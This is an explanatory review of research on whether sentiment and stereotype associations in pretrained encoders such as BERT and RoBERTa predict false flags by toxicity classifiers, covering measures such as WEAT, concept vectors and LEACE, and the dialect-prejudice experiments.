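# Sentiment and harmful-content associations in pretrained language models as an indicator of downstream bias

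## Associations inside a model and errors in a classifier

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned the statistical patterns of a language from a large body of text but has not yet been adapted to a particular task. Some of these patterns link identity terms, which are words that name social groups, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "deaf", to negative sentiment, profanity, violent crime, extremism or discrimination. An association is a model's measurable tendency to link an identity term with a concept. Developers build text classifiers, such as detectors of toxic comments and hate speech, on pretrained models, and some of these classifiers flag harmless sentences for containing an identity term. Researchers have studied whether associations inside the model predict such errors. Most of their evidence concerns negative sentiment, and very little concerns extremism or discrimination.

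The models are mainly encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a classifier can use. The best known are BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa. Both are small and old by current standards, but models of this type are still used. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, lists encoder classifiers among the specialised models suited to bounded decisions such as spam filtering and safety checks. Such models can return a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large generative model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

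### From masked words to a toxicity classifier

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained their encoder on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model has to predict each of them from the text on both sides. In 80% of these cases a mask symbol takes the token's place, in 10% a random token does, and in 10% the original stays where it was. The mixture is there because the mask symbol never occurs once the model is at work on a real task. For every chosen position the model computes a probability for each entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and training adjusts the weights so as to raise

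log P(original token | surrounding text).

BERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another in the source document.

The training objective does not distinguish grammar from stereotype. If two words often appear together in the training text, the model predicts better by linking them. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey of bias measures. When BERT fills in a blank followed by "is a doctor", it assigns "He" a probability of 0.615.

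An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word or a text. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence, so "stick" has different embeddings in "a stick" and "let's stick to". In the smaller of the two original BERT models, which has 12 layers and 110 million weights, each vector has 768 numbers.

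To make a toxicity classifier, a developer adds one layer. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the vector C that the last layer yields at that marker stands for the text as a whole. The classification layer is a matrix W with one row per label, and the predicted probabilities are

softmax(C Wᵀ),

where softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two labels, toxic and harmless, W holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, and these are the only new weights. The developer then trains the whole model further on labelled comments. This step is fine-tuning, and it is cheap: Devlin and colleagues report that anyone can replicate all their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors. It changes all 110 million weights, though, and not just the 1,536. What the model absorbed in pretraining is therefore only a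 starting point, which the labelled examples may preserve or overwrite.

Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that C, the vector the finished classifier depends on, is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. This further complicates measuring associations before fine-tuning, because C is a poor place to look for them at that stage.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained it for longer on much more data and dropped the task of judging whether one passage follows another.

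### Upstream bias, downstream bias and harm

Upstream bias is a biased association in the pretrained model, measured before anyone adapts the model to a task. Downstream bias is a difference between groups in the outputs or errors of the adapted model. Much of the literature uses the terms intrinsic and extrinsic bias instead. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) uses "intrinsic" for measures of the geometry of embeddings, such as whether words for men lie closer to words about careers than words for women do. It uses "extrinsic" for measures that compare how well an application performs on language about, or from, different groups.

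A related distinction, which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) credits to Crawford (2017), is between representational harm, a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, and allocational harm, a decision that distributes something unfairly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives loans and jobs as examples of what is allocated, and adds that representational harm is often upstream of allocational harm but is also damaging in its own right. A model that completes sentences about Muslims with insults causes representational harm even if nobody builds a classifier on it. Research has focused much more on representational harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) sorted papers on techniques by the harm they address, and four fell under allocational harm and more than forty under stereotyping.

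Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), at Google's Jigsaw unit, pointed out in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that whom a biased classifier harms depends on how it is used. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives high scores to comments that contain the word "gay", whatever their content. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people who want to discuss gay life are at a disadvantage. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first, those people may have their comments published sooner than everyone else. If the site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, perhaps no author is harmed. The team therefore used "bias" for the model and "unfairness" for the effects of its use.

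### Measuring an association

Most measures of association in embeddings start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

The standard test built on it is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which times how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a single word w, the score

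s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

is positive if w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y).

In some later papers, including those by Delobelle and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the formula for s has a maximum where the original has a mean.

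An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the one pleasant word be (1, 0) and the one unpleasant word (0, 1). Group X has the names (5, 0) and (3, 4); group Y has (4, 3) and (0, 5). All four names have length 5, so the cosines are easy to read off:

| Name | Cosine with pleasant | Cosine with unpleasant | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: (5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| X: (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
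| Y: (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Y: (0, 5) | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The mean score is 0.4 for X and −0.4 for Y, a difference of 0.8. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.72, so d is about 1.11. Psychologists usually consider a d above 0.8 large. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work, notes that the maximum is 2.0. With only one word in each target set, d would reach that maximum unless both words had the same score, so it would be useless as a measure.

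WEAT's significance test regroups the target words into every possible pair of equal sets and counts how often the difference exceeds the observed one. Four names allow six regroupings. One of them, with (5, 0) and (4, 3) together as X, gives a bigger difference, so the p-value is 1/6. A large effect size from so few words is weak evidence. Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists. In GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, they found effect sizes on pleasantness of 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.41 for European American against African American names.

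WEAT also measures only the difference between two groups. If the four scores above were 0.9 and 0.8 for X and 0.5 and 0.4 for Y, every name would be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, yet d would rise to 1.94. So the 1.21 that Caliskan and colleagues report for young against old people's names does not show that old people's names lie near unpleasant words. This matters for predicting errors because a toxicity classifier scores one comment at a time and does not compare two groups. Other measures score each group by itself. Some use a concept vector, which is a direction in embedding space that stands for a concept. Others use a negative sentiment score, which is the average negativity of the words a model puts in the blank of a sentence about the group.

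### Measuring false flags

On the downstream side the usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags. For an identity term t it is

FPR(t) = (harmless comments containing t that the classifier flags) / (all harmless comments containing t).

The gap is FPR(t) minus the rate for all harmless comments, and the ratio is FPR(t) divided by that overall rate.

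In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless comments, 50 contain the word "gay", as in "I am a gay man". A classifier wrongly flags 20 of those 50 and 38 of the other 950. The false positive rate is 40% for comments containing "gay" and 5.8% overall, a gap of 34.2 percentage points and a ratio of 6.9. If the baseline is instead the 4% rate for comments without the word, the gap is 36 points and the ratio is 10. A published gap or ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated.

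The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the developer raises the threshold, and the classifier now wrongly flags 5 of the 50 comments with "gay" and 5 of the other 950. Far fewer comments are wrongly flagged, but half of them contain "gay". The overall rate falls to 1% and the rate for "gay" to 10%, so the gap shrinks to 9 points while the ratio grows to 10.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the ratio to the overall rate and plot its logarithm, so zero means no difference. The equation printed in their paper counts toxic comments that the classifier misses, but their description in words matches the definition above. A false positive rate measures how often harmless text is censored, but it doesn't capture the other harm that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe in hate speech detection, which is that false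 negatives leave abuse of a minority in place.

### A test with identity terms

Much of the later work takes its data and its list of identity terms from Dixon and colleagues. They started from a fault in early toxicity classifiers, which gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to probably make a reader leave the discussion.

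The team hand-picked 51 identity terms and counted how often each occurred. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.2% and 0.1% for "Muslim". Of the held-out test comments, 9.6% were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that labeled all of them toxic would have been right more often than not.

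Dixon and colleagues tested for this fault with artificial sentences, because real harmless comments that mention gay people may differ from other harmless comments in length, subject or tone. They wrote phrase templates with a slot for an identity term and labeled each one in advance, marking "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "[term] people are just like everyone else" as harmless, and "I hate all [term]" and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" as toxic. Filling the slots produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with every term equally represented at about 1,500 sentences each. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the documentation for the project's code, describes a later version with 89,000 sentences, which a script generated from templates and word lists. Because every term appears in the same templates, a higher false positive rate for "gay" than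 for "Canadian" can only reflect how the classifier responds to the word.

In the same paper, the team tested the cause by training three versions of a convolutional neural network, an older design than BERT, ten times each. The first version used the original comments. The second added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless and chose so that each over-represented term had a normal share of toxic examples at each text length. The third was a control that added 4,620 random passages instead. The team measured the bias by summing |FPR − FPR(t)| over all terms. The total was 74.13 for the original, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the balanced version. (The sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 for a single network, so the totals presumably pool the ten training runs.) Adding the balanced passages increased the training data by less than 4% but reduced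 the measured disparity by more than a quarter, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Template sentences are short and stilted, and a classifier might treat them differently from what people write. The follow-up paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), introduced a large set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity, along with metrics that do not depend on a threshold. The list of terms has also grown. The HolisticBias dataset, from *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), has nearly 600 descriptors across 13 demographic axes.

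### The bias transfer hypothesis

The balancing experiment traced some false flags to the labelled comments, and the bias transfer hypothesis proposes the pretrained model as another source. In the strong form that Steed and colleagues set out, stereotypes and other biased associations pass from the pretrained model through fine-tuning into later tasks, where they cause further harm. In the weaker form, the pretrained model at least mostly determines the downstream harm, but not necessarily through those associations. The weaker form could therefore hold even if WEAT and similar tests did not predict a classifier's errors, because the pretrained model could shape those errors through some property that no association test measures.

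In a very simple system, a model's associations are certain to carry over into the classifier's errors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a sentiment tool that scores each word by its closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words and adds up the scores. Applied to film reviews, it would rate a sentence higher with a European American name than with an African American name, because it computes the rating directly from these associations. In a fine-tuned encoder, the associations may not carry over, because training on labelled examples has altered every weight between them and the output.

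A correlation between the upstream score and the false positive rate would not prove transfer either. The books and web pages used for pretraining and the comments used for fine-tuning come from the same culture. If people often use "gay" as an insult in both, the two measures will rise together even if fine-tuning erases everything the encoder had learned about the word. In that case, the upstream score could still serve as a warning, but removing the association from the encoder would not reduce the false positives.

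A reliable warning of this kind would be useful because one pretrained model can be used in many classifiers, and a single measurement would cover them all. The measurement needs only word lists or sentence templates, so a developer could run it before collecting labelled comments or deciding what the classifier is for. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) make the same case in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* for large general-purpose models, for which nobody can test every use.

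They doubt, however, that current measurements can do this, and point to two studies of gender and occupation in large models. In one, the models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. In the other, a model gave men's and women's résumés equivalent scores when their quality was comparable. Someone who had run only the name test would have predicted a disparity in hiring that the résumé test did not find. Researchers commonly treated association scores as predictors well before anyone tested that assumption. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers at the main conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version, and knew of no earlier research confirming that less bias in the embeddings meant less bias in the application.

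## Finding concepts as directions in embedding space

WEAT compares lists of words that the researcher picks in advance, whereas a concept vector can score any text, including one that never names the concept. To use concept vectors to measure whether a model links Muslims with crime, a researcher needs one direction for Muslims and another for crime, and the result depends on the quality of both. Two studies from Bielefeld University examined the first half of this problem, whether simple methods can find identity groups in the embeddings of pretrained models. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) compared learned concept vectors, concept bottleneck models and bias subspaces.

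### Building the directions

The usual way to learn a concept vector is logistic regression. The researcher collects texts with labels that mark whether each one mentions the group, and a pretrained model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each text into an embedding h. Logistic regression then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

P(group | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for texts that mention the group and close to 0 for the rest. Since w has one number for each dimension of the embedding, it is itself a direction in embedding space, the one along which the predicted probability rises fastest. For a new text, the dot product w · h measures how strongly the concept is present. With several groups, Schröder and colleagues fitted one vector per group against all other texts.

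A concept bottleneck model learns the concepts and a task together. The embedding passes through two parallel layers, one trained to match the identity labels and one left free, and a small network predicts the task label (a profession, say, or toxicity) from both. Training minimises

λ × concept loss + prediction loss,

with λ set to 0.5 here. The task therefore influences the concept directions, and the method needs data with both kinds of label.

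A bias subspace needs no training. The researcher chooses terms for each of n groups and averages their embeddings to get a mean vector ê_i for group i. The direction for that group is

a_i = ê_i − μ, where μ = (ê_1 + … + ê_n) / n.

Suppose the two-dimensional mean vectors for Christian, Jewish and Muslim terms are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). Their mean, μ, is (2, 3), and subtracting it from each vector gives the directions (1, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 3). The subtraction removes what the religious terms have in common and leaves what distinguishes each group. With only two groups, the directions are exact opposites, so a comment that mentions both men and women may score near zero for both. Schröder and colleagues encountered this problem with gender.

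### Concepts learned on one dataset and tested on another

The team used short biographies with gender labels, tweets labelled by dialect, the stereotypical sentences from the CrowS-Pairs test set, and the comments with identity labels from Borkan and colleagues, usually known as the Jigsaw data. They scored the learned concepts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that mention the group) and recall (the share of texts mentioning the group that the classifier flags).

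| Test data | Concept vector, same data | Concept vector, other data | Bottleneck, same data | Bottleneck, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | – | 0.37 | – | 0.45 |
| Tweets by dialect | – | 0.08 | – | 0.005 |

A gender vector learned from biographies classifies them almost perfectly, but one learned from other data does not work on them. Its F1 of 0.45 is worse than the 0.67 a classifier would get by always answering "woman", if half the biographies are about women. One likely reason is that the gender labels in the biographies come from pronouns, so a vector learned there may largely detect "he" and "she", while online comments mention women in many other ways. The constant b may also account for some of the loss, because F1 depends on the classifier's threshold as well as on the direction.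 The tweets are a harder case because the vectors had learned mentions of race, while the labels recorded dialect.

The Jigsaw row matters most for toxicity classifiers, and even a vector learned on the same comments reached only 0.38 there. That figure is an average over gender, ethnicity, religion and disability, and most comments in the dataset mention no group, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.91.

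Bias subspaces have no natural threshold, so the team compared them with the other methods by correlating scores with labels. The learned methods did slightly better overall, and they did best on groups with many examples. Bias subspaces gave better estimates for marginalised groups than for majority groups, which is useful because marginalised groups are the ones at risk of false flags. Gender and religion were easier to find than race and disability.

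Encoders did better than decoders, which generate text from left to right. A commercial embedding model from OpenAI did better than both, perhaps because its vectors have 1.5 to 2 times as many dimensions. Averaging the vectors of all tokens worked better than using only the vector of BERT's special [CLS] token, which fits the warning by Devlin and colleagues that this vector means little before fine-tuning. The team concluded that none of the methods "produced convincing results out-of-the-box".

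### Linear and non-linear classifiers

All these methods assume that a concept lies along a straight line in embedding space. If models encode identity groups in a more complicated way, that would explain the poor results. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this assumption in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026) by training two classifiers on the same embeddings, a linear layer and a small neural network with one hidden layer. They used eight datasets and models of up to 7 billion weights from eleven families, including BERT and RoBERTa.

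The linear classifier did better than the neural network overall, but the difference was negligible. Cohen's d, the average difference in units of standard deviation, was 0.079. With so many paired results, even this difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Which classifier did better varied by dataset and language model. The linear classifier did better on CrowS-Pairs (d = 0.35) and with BERT (0.24) and RoBERTa (0.29). The neural network did better on Jigsaw (0.47), on the dialect tweets (0.55) and with DeBERTa, a later encoder (0.28).

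The linear layer's performance depended much more on the data. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives a score equal to the share of texts that carry the label.

| Dataset | Labels mark | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | gender, by pronoun | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WinoQueer | groups in handcrafted statements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
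| StereoSet | groups in handcrafted statements | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| CrowS-Pairs | groups in handcrafted statements | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Jigsaw | any mention of a group | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| SBIC | groups that hate speech targets | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ImplicitHate | groups that hate speech targets | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The poor results in the last two rows may be due to the datasets' labels rather than the encoders. In those datasets, a harmless remark about Muslims has no "Muslim" label, so a vector that correctly detects every mention of Muslims is scored as wrong on that remark.

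The neural network's advantage on Jigsaw could have come from memorising quirks in the labels. Schröder and colleagues checked this by testing the models that had seemed to benefit on other datasets. Networks trained on Jigsaw still outperformed the linear layer on those datasets, but networks trained on SBIC did worse than it. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC or ImplicitHate, so a non-linear classifier may need more data than most bias datasets contain. The team recommends starting with linear methods. Neither Bielefeld study measured whether the group directions lie close to negative sentiment, or whether they predict a classifier's errors.

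### BiasLens

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, did compare directions with each other. Their method, BiasLens, takes a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female" or positive and negative sentiment. It works on large generative models and has three steps:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about it, and 150 random web excerpts serve as the contrast. Logistic regression finds a concept vector at every layer of the model.
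2. The model reads a neutral prompt. At each layer the program keeps adding the concept vector to the model's internal state until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features, then encodes the final layer with and without this push. The difference between the two normalised encodings is a vector C that represents the concept.
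3. The bias score is |cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2)|.

The score uses an absolute value, so it shows how strongly a term leans toward one of two concepts but not which one. For example, a high score for "Muslim" between positive and negative sentiment would not show which sentiment the term is closer to. Predicting when harmless content will be wrongly flagged would require keeping the sign.

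The team reports strong agreement with established measures, but the sentiment test did not involve social groups. It used six review topics as target concepts: food, service and price for restaurants, and music, comedy and acting for films. For each topic, the team measured the difference in the model's sentiment classification F1 between positive and negative reviews, then compared the resulting ranking of topics with the BiasLens ranking. The rank correlation was 0.94 for both Gemma 2 models and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. With six topics, a correlation of 0.94 means swapping two adjacent topics in one ranking would make it match the other.

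Agreement with three other measures of the same outputs was inconsistent. On Llama, the correlation was −0.94 with the gap in true positive rates and 1.00 with a measure of differences between groups' sentiment scores. The team used a different neutral prompt for each model, chosen partly for its sensitivity to the push. They acknowledge that relying on one prompt could make the results vary.

A second test, on gender and 40 occupations, compared BiasLens with the sentence version of WEAT. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.73 on the Gemma models and 0.42 on Llama, where the BiasLens scores barely differed, all falling between 0 and 0.008. This test shows only that the two association measures partly agree. BiasLens therefore has some support as a measure of how models treat topics in reviews, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts errors about social groups.

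### Removing a direction

If an association lies along a direction, a developer can try to delete it. Projection debiasing subtracts from an embedding h its component along the concept's direction v, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and two versions of a comment that differ only in the group they name have embeddings (2, 1) and (5, 5). Their dot products with v are 2 and 7. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from the first and 7v = (4.2, 5.6) from the second gives (0.8, −0.6) both times, so no classifier built on the result can treat the two comments differently. This depends on the choice of v. With v = (1, 0), the results would be (0, 1) and (0, 5), and a new classifier could tell the comments apart by the second number. To remove several perpendicular directions, the formula subtracts the component along each in turn, but *FairLangProc* (2025), a paper on a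 software package for fairness methods, notes that developers usually remove only one.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, applied projection to BERT with a method called SentDebias. They swapped matched terms, such as "he" and "she" or "church" and "mosque", within sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and other sources, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the matched sentences differ most. Subtracting the gender component lowered the average effect size on six WEAT-style tests from 0.354 to 0.256. On one of the six, the bias grew and changed sign, from 0.108 to −0.437. Accuracy on three language tasks dropped by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

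Liang and colleagues' results are also relevant to the bias transfer hypothesis. Fine-tuning BERT on film reviews, with no debiasing, changed one gender score from 0.477 to 0.036 and another from 0.254 to 1.153. They had to estimate the directions again after each fine-tuning. An association score from the pretrained model may therefore no longer apply to the finished classifier.

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when removal succeeds against linear classifiers. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the concept if and only if the average embedding is the same for every group. Their formula achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings:

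r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean of x).

Here W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that still vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The team tested gender erasure on BERT embeddings of biographies, with a classifier that predicts professions. Before erasure, the classifier's true positive rates for women and men differed by 0.198 on a typical profession. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two points. But when the team refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This last figure is more relevant to a developer who starts from a debiased encoder, because the developer will always fit a new classifier on top.

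He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that helps explain how a gap between groups can survive erasure. Suppose that 60% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic and 10% of the others are, and that a linear score averages m₁ on toxic comments and m₀ on harmless ones, regardless of whom they mention. The overall average is then 0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ for comments that mention gay people and 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ for the rest, a difference of 0.5(m₁ − m₀). LEACE forces this difference to zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and the score no longer separates toxic from harmless comments on average. If the score still separates them, the two groups' average scores must differ on toxic comments, harmless ones or both. A false positive rate is calculated on harmless comments alone, so erasing a group from the embeddings as a whole does not guarantee equal false positive rates.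 He and colleagues ran their experiments on chest X-rays and photographs of faces, but the algebra is the same for text.

A fine-tuned encoder is non-linear, so its many layers may recover information that a linear erasure method has hidden. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes erasure against non-linear classifiers as an open challenge.

### Decodable information and used information

Researchers find a concept vector by training a classifier, called a probe, on a model's embeddings. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may not use that direction at all. This is the main objection to measuring bias from a model's embeddings. An encoder's embeddings could clearly link "Muslim" to crime without that link ever affecting a toxicity score.

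One way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept from its embeddings and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for grammatical properties in BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced embeddings. As a control, they instead removed the same number of random directions.

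A probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe for part of speech (noun, verb and so on) reached 92%, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random control cut it only to 90%. Of these two properties, only part of speech mattered to the output at that point in the model. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was 0.09, although six cases are too few to establish that there is no relation.

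Removing a concept from embeddings can also give misleading results. To erase the grammatical links between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random dimensions reduced it to 12%, so the result is weak evidence about grammar. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, which needed to remove only 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the older method. Removal had a mild effect in the first eight layers and the largest effect in layer 11, whereas probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers.

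Later experiments found the same gap in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Switching off features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. For social bias, however, there is some evidence of a causal link. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in a language model's input embeddings also changed its downstream bias.

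Information that a pretrained encoder holds but does not use can still matter, because fine-tuning can put it to use. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies. With ordinary training data, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates correlated at 0.76 with the share of women in each profession. When they dropped examples until every profession had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation fell to 0.32, but a probe could still extract gender almost as easily as before. They then retrained only the final classification layer, and the correlation rose to 0.70.

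## Violent crime, extremism and discrimination as associated concepts

Researchers have mostly measured associations with violent crime using the words a model predicts rather than concept vectors. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments. Its main prompts never mention race and give the models, which include RoBERTa, only a short text in one of two dialects.

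### Adjectives for a speaker

The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings of two languages or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". A second set has 2,000 tweets in each dialect that are not translations of each other. The pairs isolate the effect of grammar, wording and spelling. The unpaired tweets are closer to real use, because dialect and topic tend to go together.

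Each tweet goes into a sentence such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', followed by a blank, and RoBERTa computes the probability of each candidate adjective in the blank. With n pairs of tweets, the score of an adjective x is

q(x) = (1/n) × sum over all pairs of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)].

Suppose that "lazy" has probabilities of 2% and 1% for the first pair, 3% and 1% for the second, and 1% and 2% for the third. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.69, 1.10 and −0.69. Their average gives a score of 0.37, so the model links "lazy" more strongly with African American English. The score depends only on ratios, so a word's overall frequency doesn't affect it. A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would ever choose the word.

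The 37 adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. RoBERTa's top five for speakers of African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Three of these were also in the 1933 participants' top five for African Americans. When the prompts named Black people, RoBERTa's top five were "passionate", "musical", "radical", "loud" and "artistic". A test that relied on identity terms would therefore have missed most of the negative association.

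Training with human feedback widened this gap. The adjectives that GPT3 linked with explicit mentions of Black people averaged 0.22 on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average was 1.05 for its successor GPT3.5, which was trained with human feedback. For the dialect, the averages were −1.15 for GPT3 and −1.03 for GPT3.5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

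A general bias against unusual spelling or non-standard English does not seem to explain the results, since neither texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, nor texts with random noise accounted for them. In the preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the team also inserted features of African American English into ordinary sentences and measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives from 1933 minus the average score of the others. For RoBERTa, stereotype strength was 0.034 with one feature per sentence and 0.103 with three or more.

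The adjectives provide little evidence of associations with crime or extremism. The list does not include "criminal" or "violent", and the closest words are "aggressive" and "cruel". The closest word to extremism is "radical", which can also describe an artist. Hofmann and colleagues used a different test to study crime.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The team first replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was negative for every model they could score in full, meaning that the models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with any job. The occupations with the lowest scores, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree, while cook, soldier and guard were among those with the highest. Across the models, the occupations' scores explained 19% of the variation in their prestige ratings from a 2012 survey of Americans.

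For the verdicts, the prompt was 'He is accused of committing a crime. He says: "…" He should be', or the same with "she" or "they". The team divided the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" by their probabilities in the same prompt without a tweet, and counted whichever result was higher as the decision. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between "life" and "death". The tweets in both experiments were unrelated to any crime.

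| Model | Variation in job prestige explained | Convicted: African American / standard English | Sentenced to death: African American / standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 10.5% | 72.7% / 60.9% | 33.4% / 30.0% |
| GPT2 | 29.1% | 67.3% / 63.6% | 39.4% / 29.2% |
| T5 | 8.3% | – | 13.1% / 13.0% |
| GPT3.5 | 2.0% | 52.5% / 34.5% | 41.0% / 30.2% |
| GPT4 | – | 49.8% / 35.3% | 10.5% / 6.2% |

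Overall, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English, and the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. The differences in the table are statistically significant except those for death sentences in T5 and job prestige in GPT3.5. The conviction results exclude T5 because its vocabulary does not have single tokens for the two verdicts. The prestige results exclude GPT4 because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable words.

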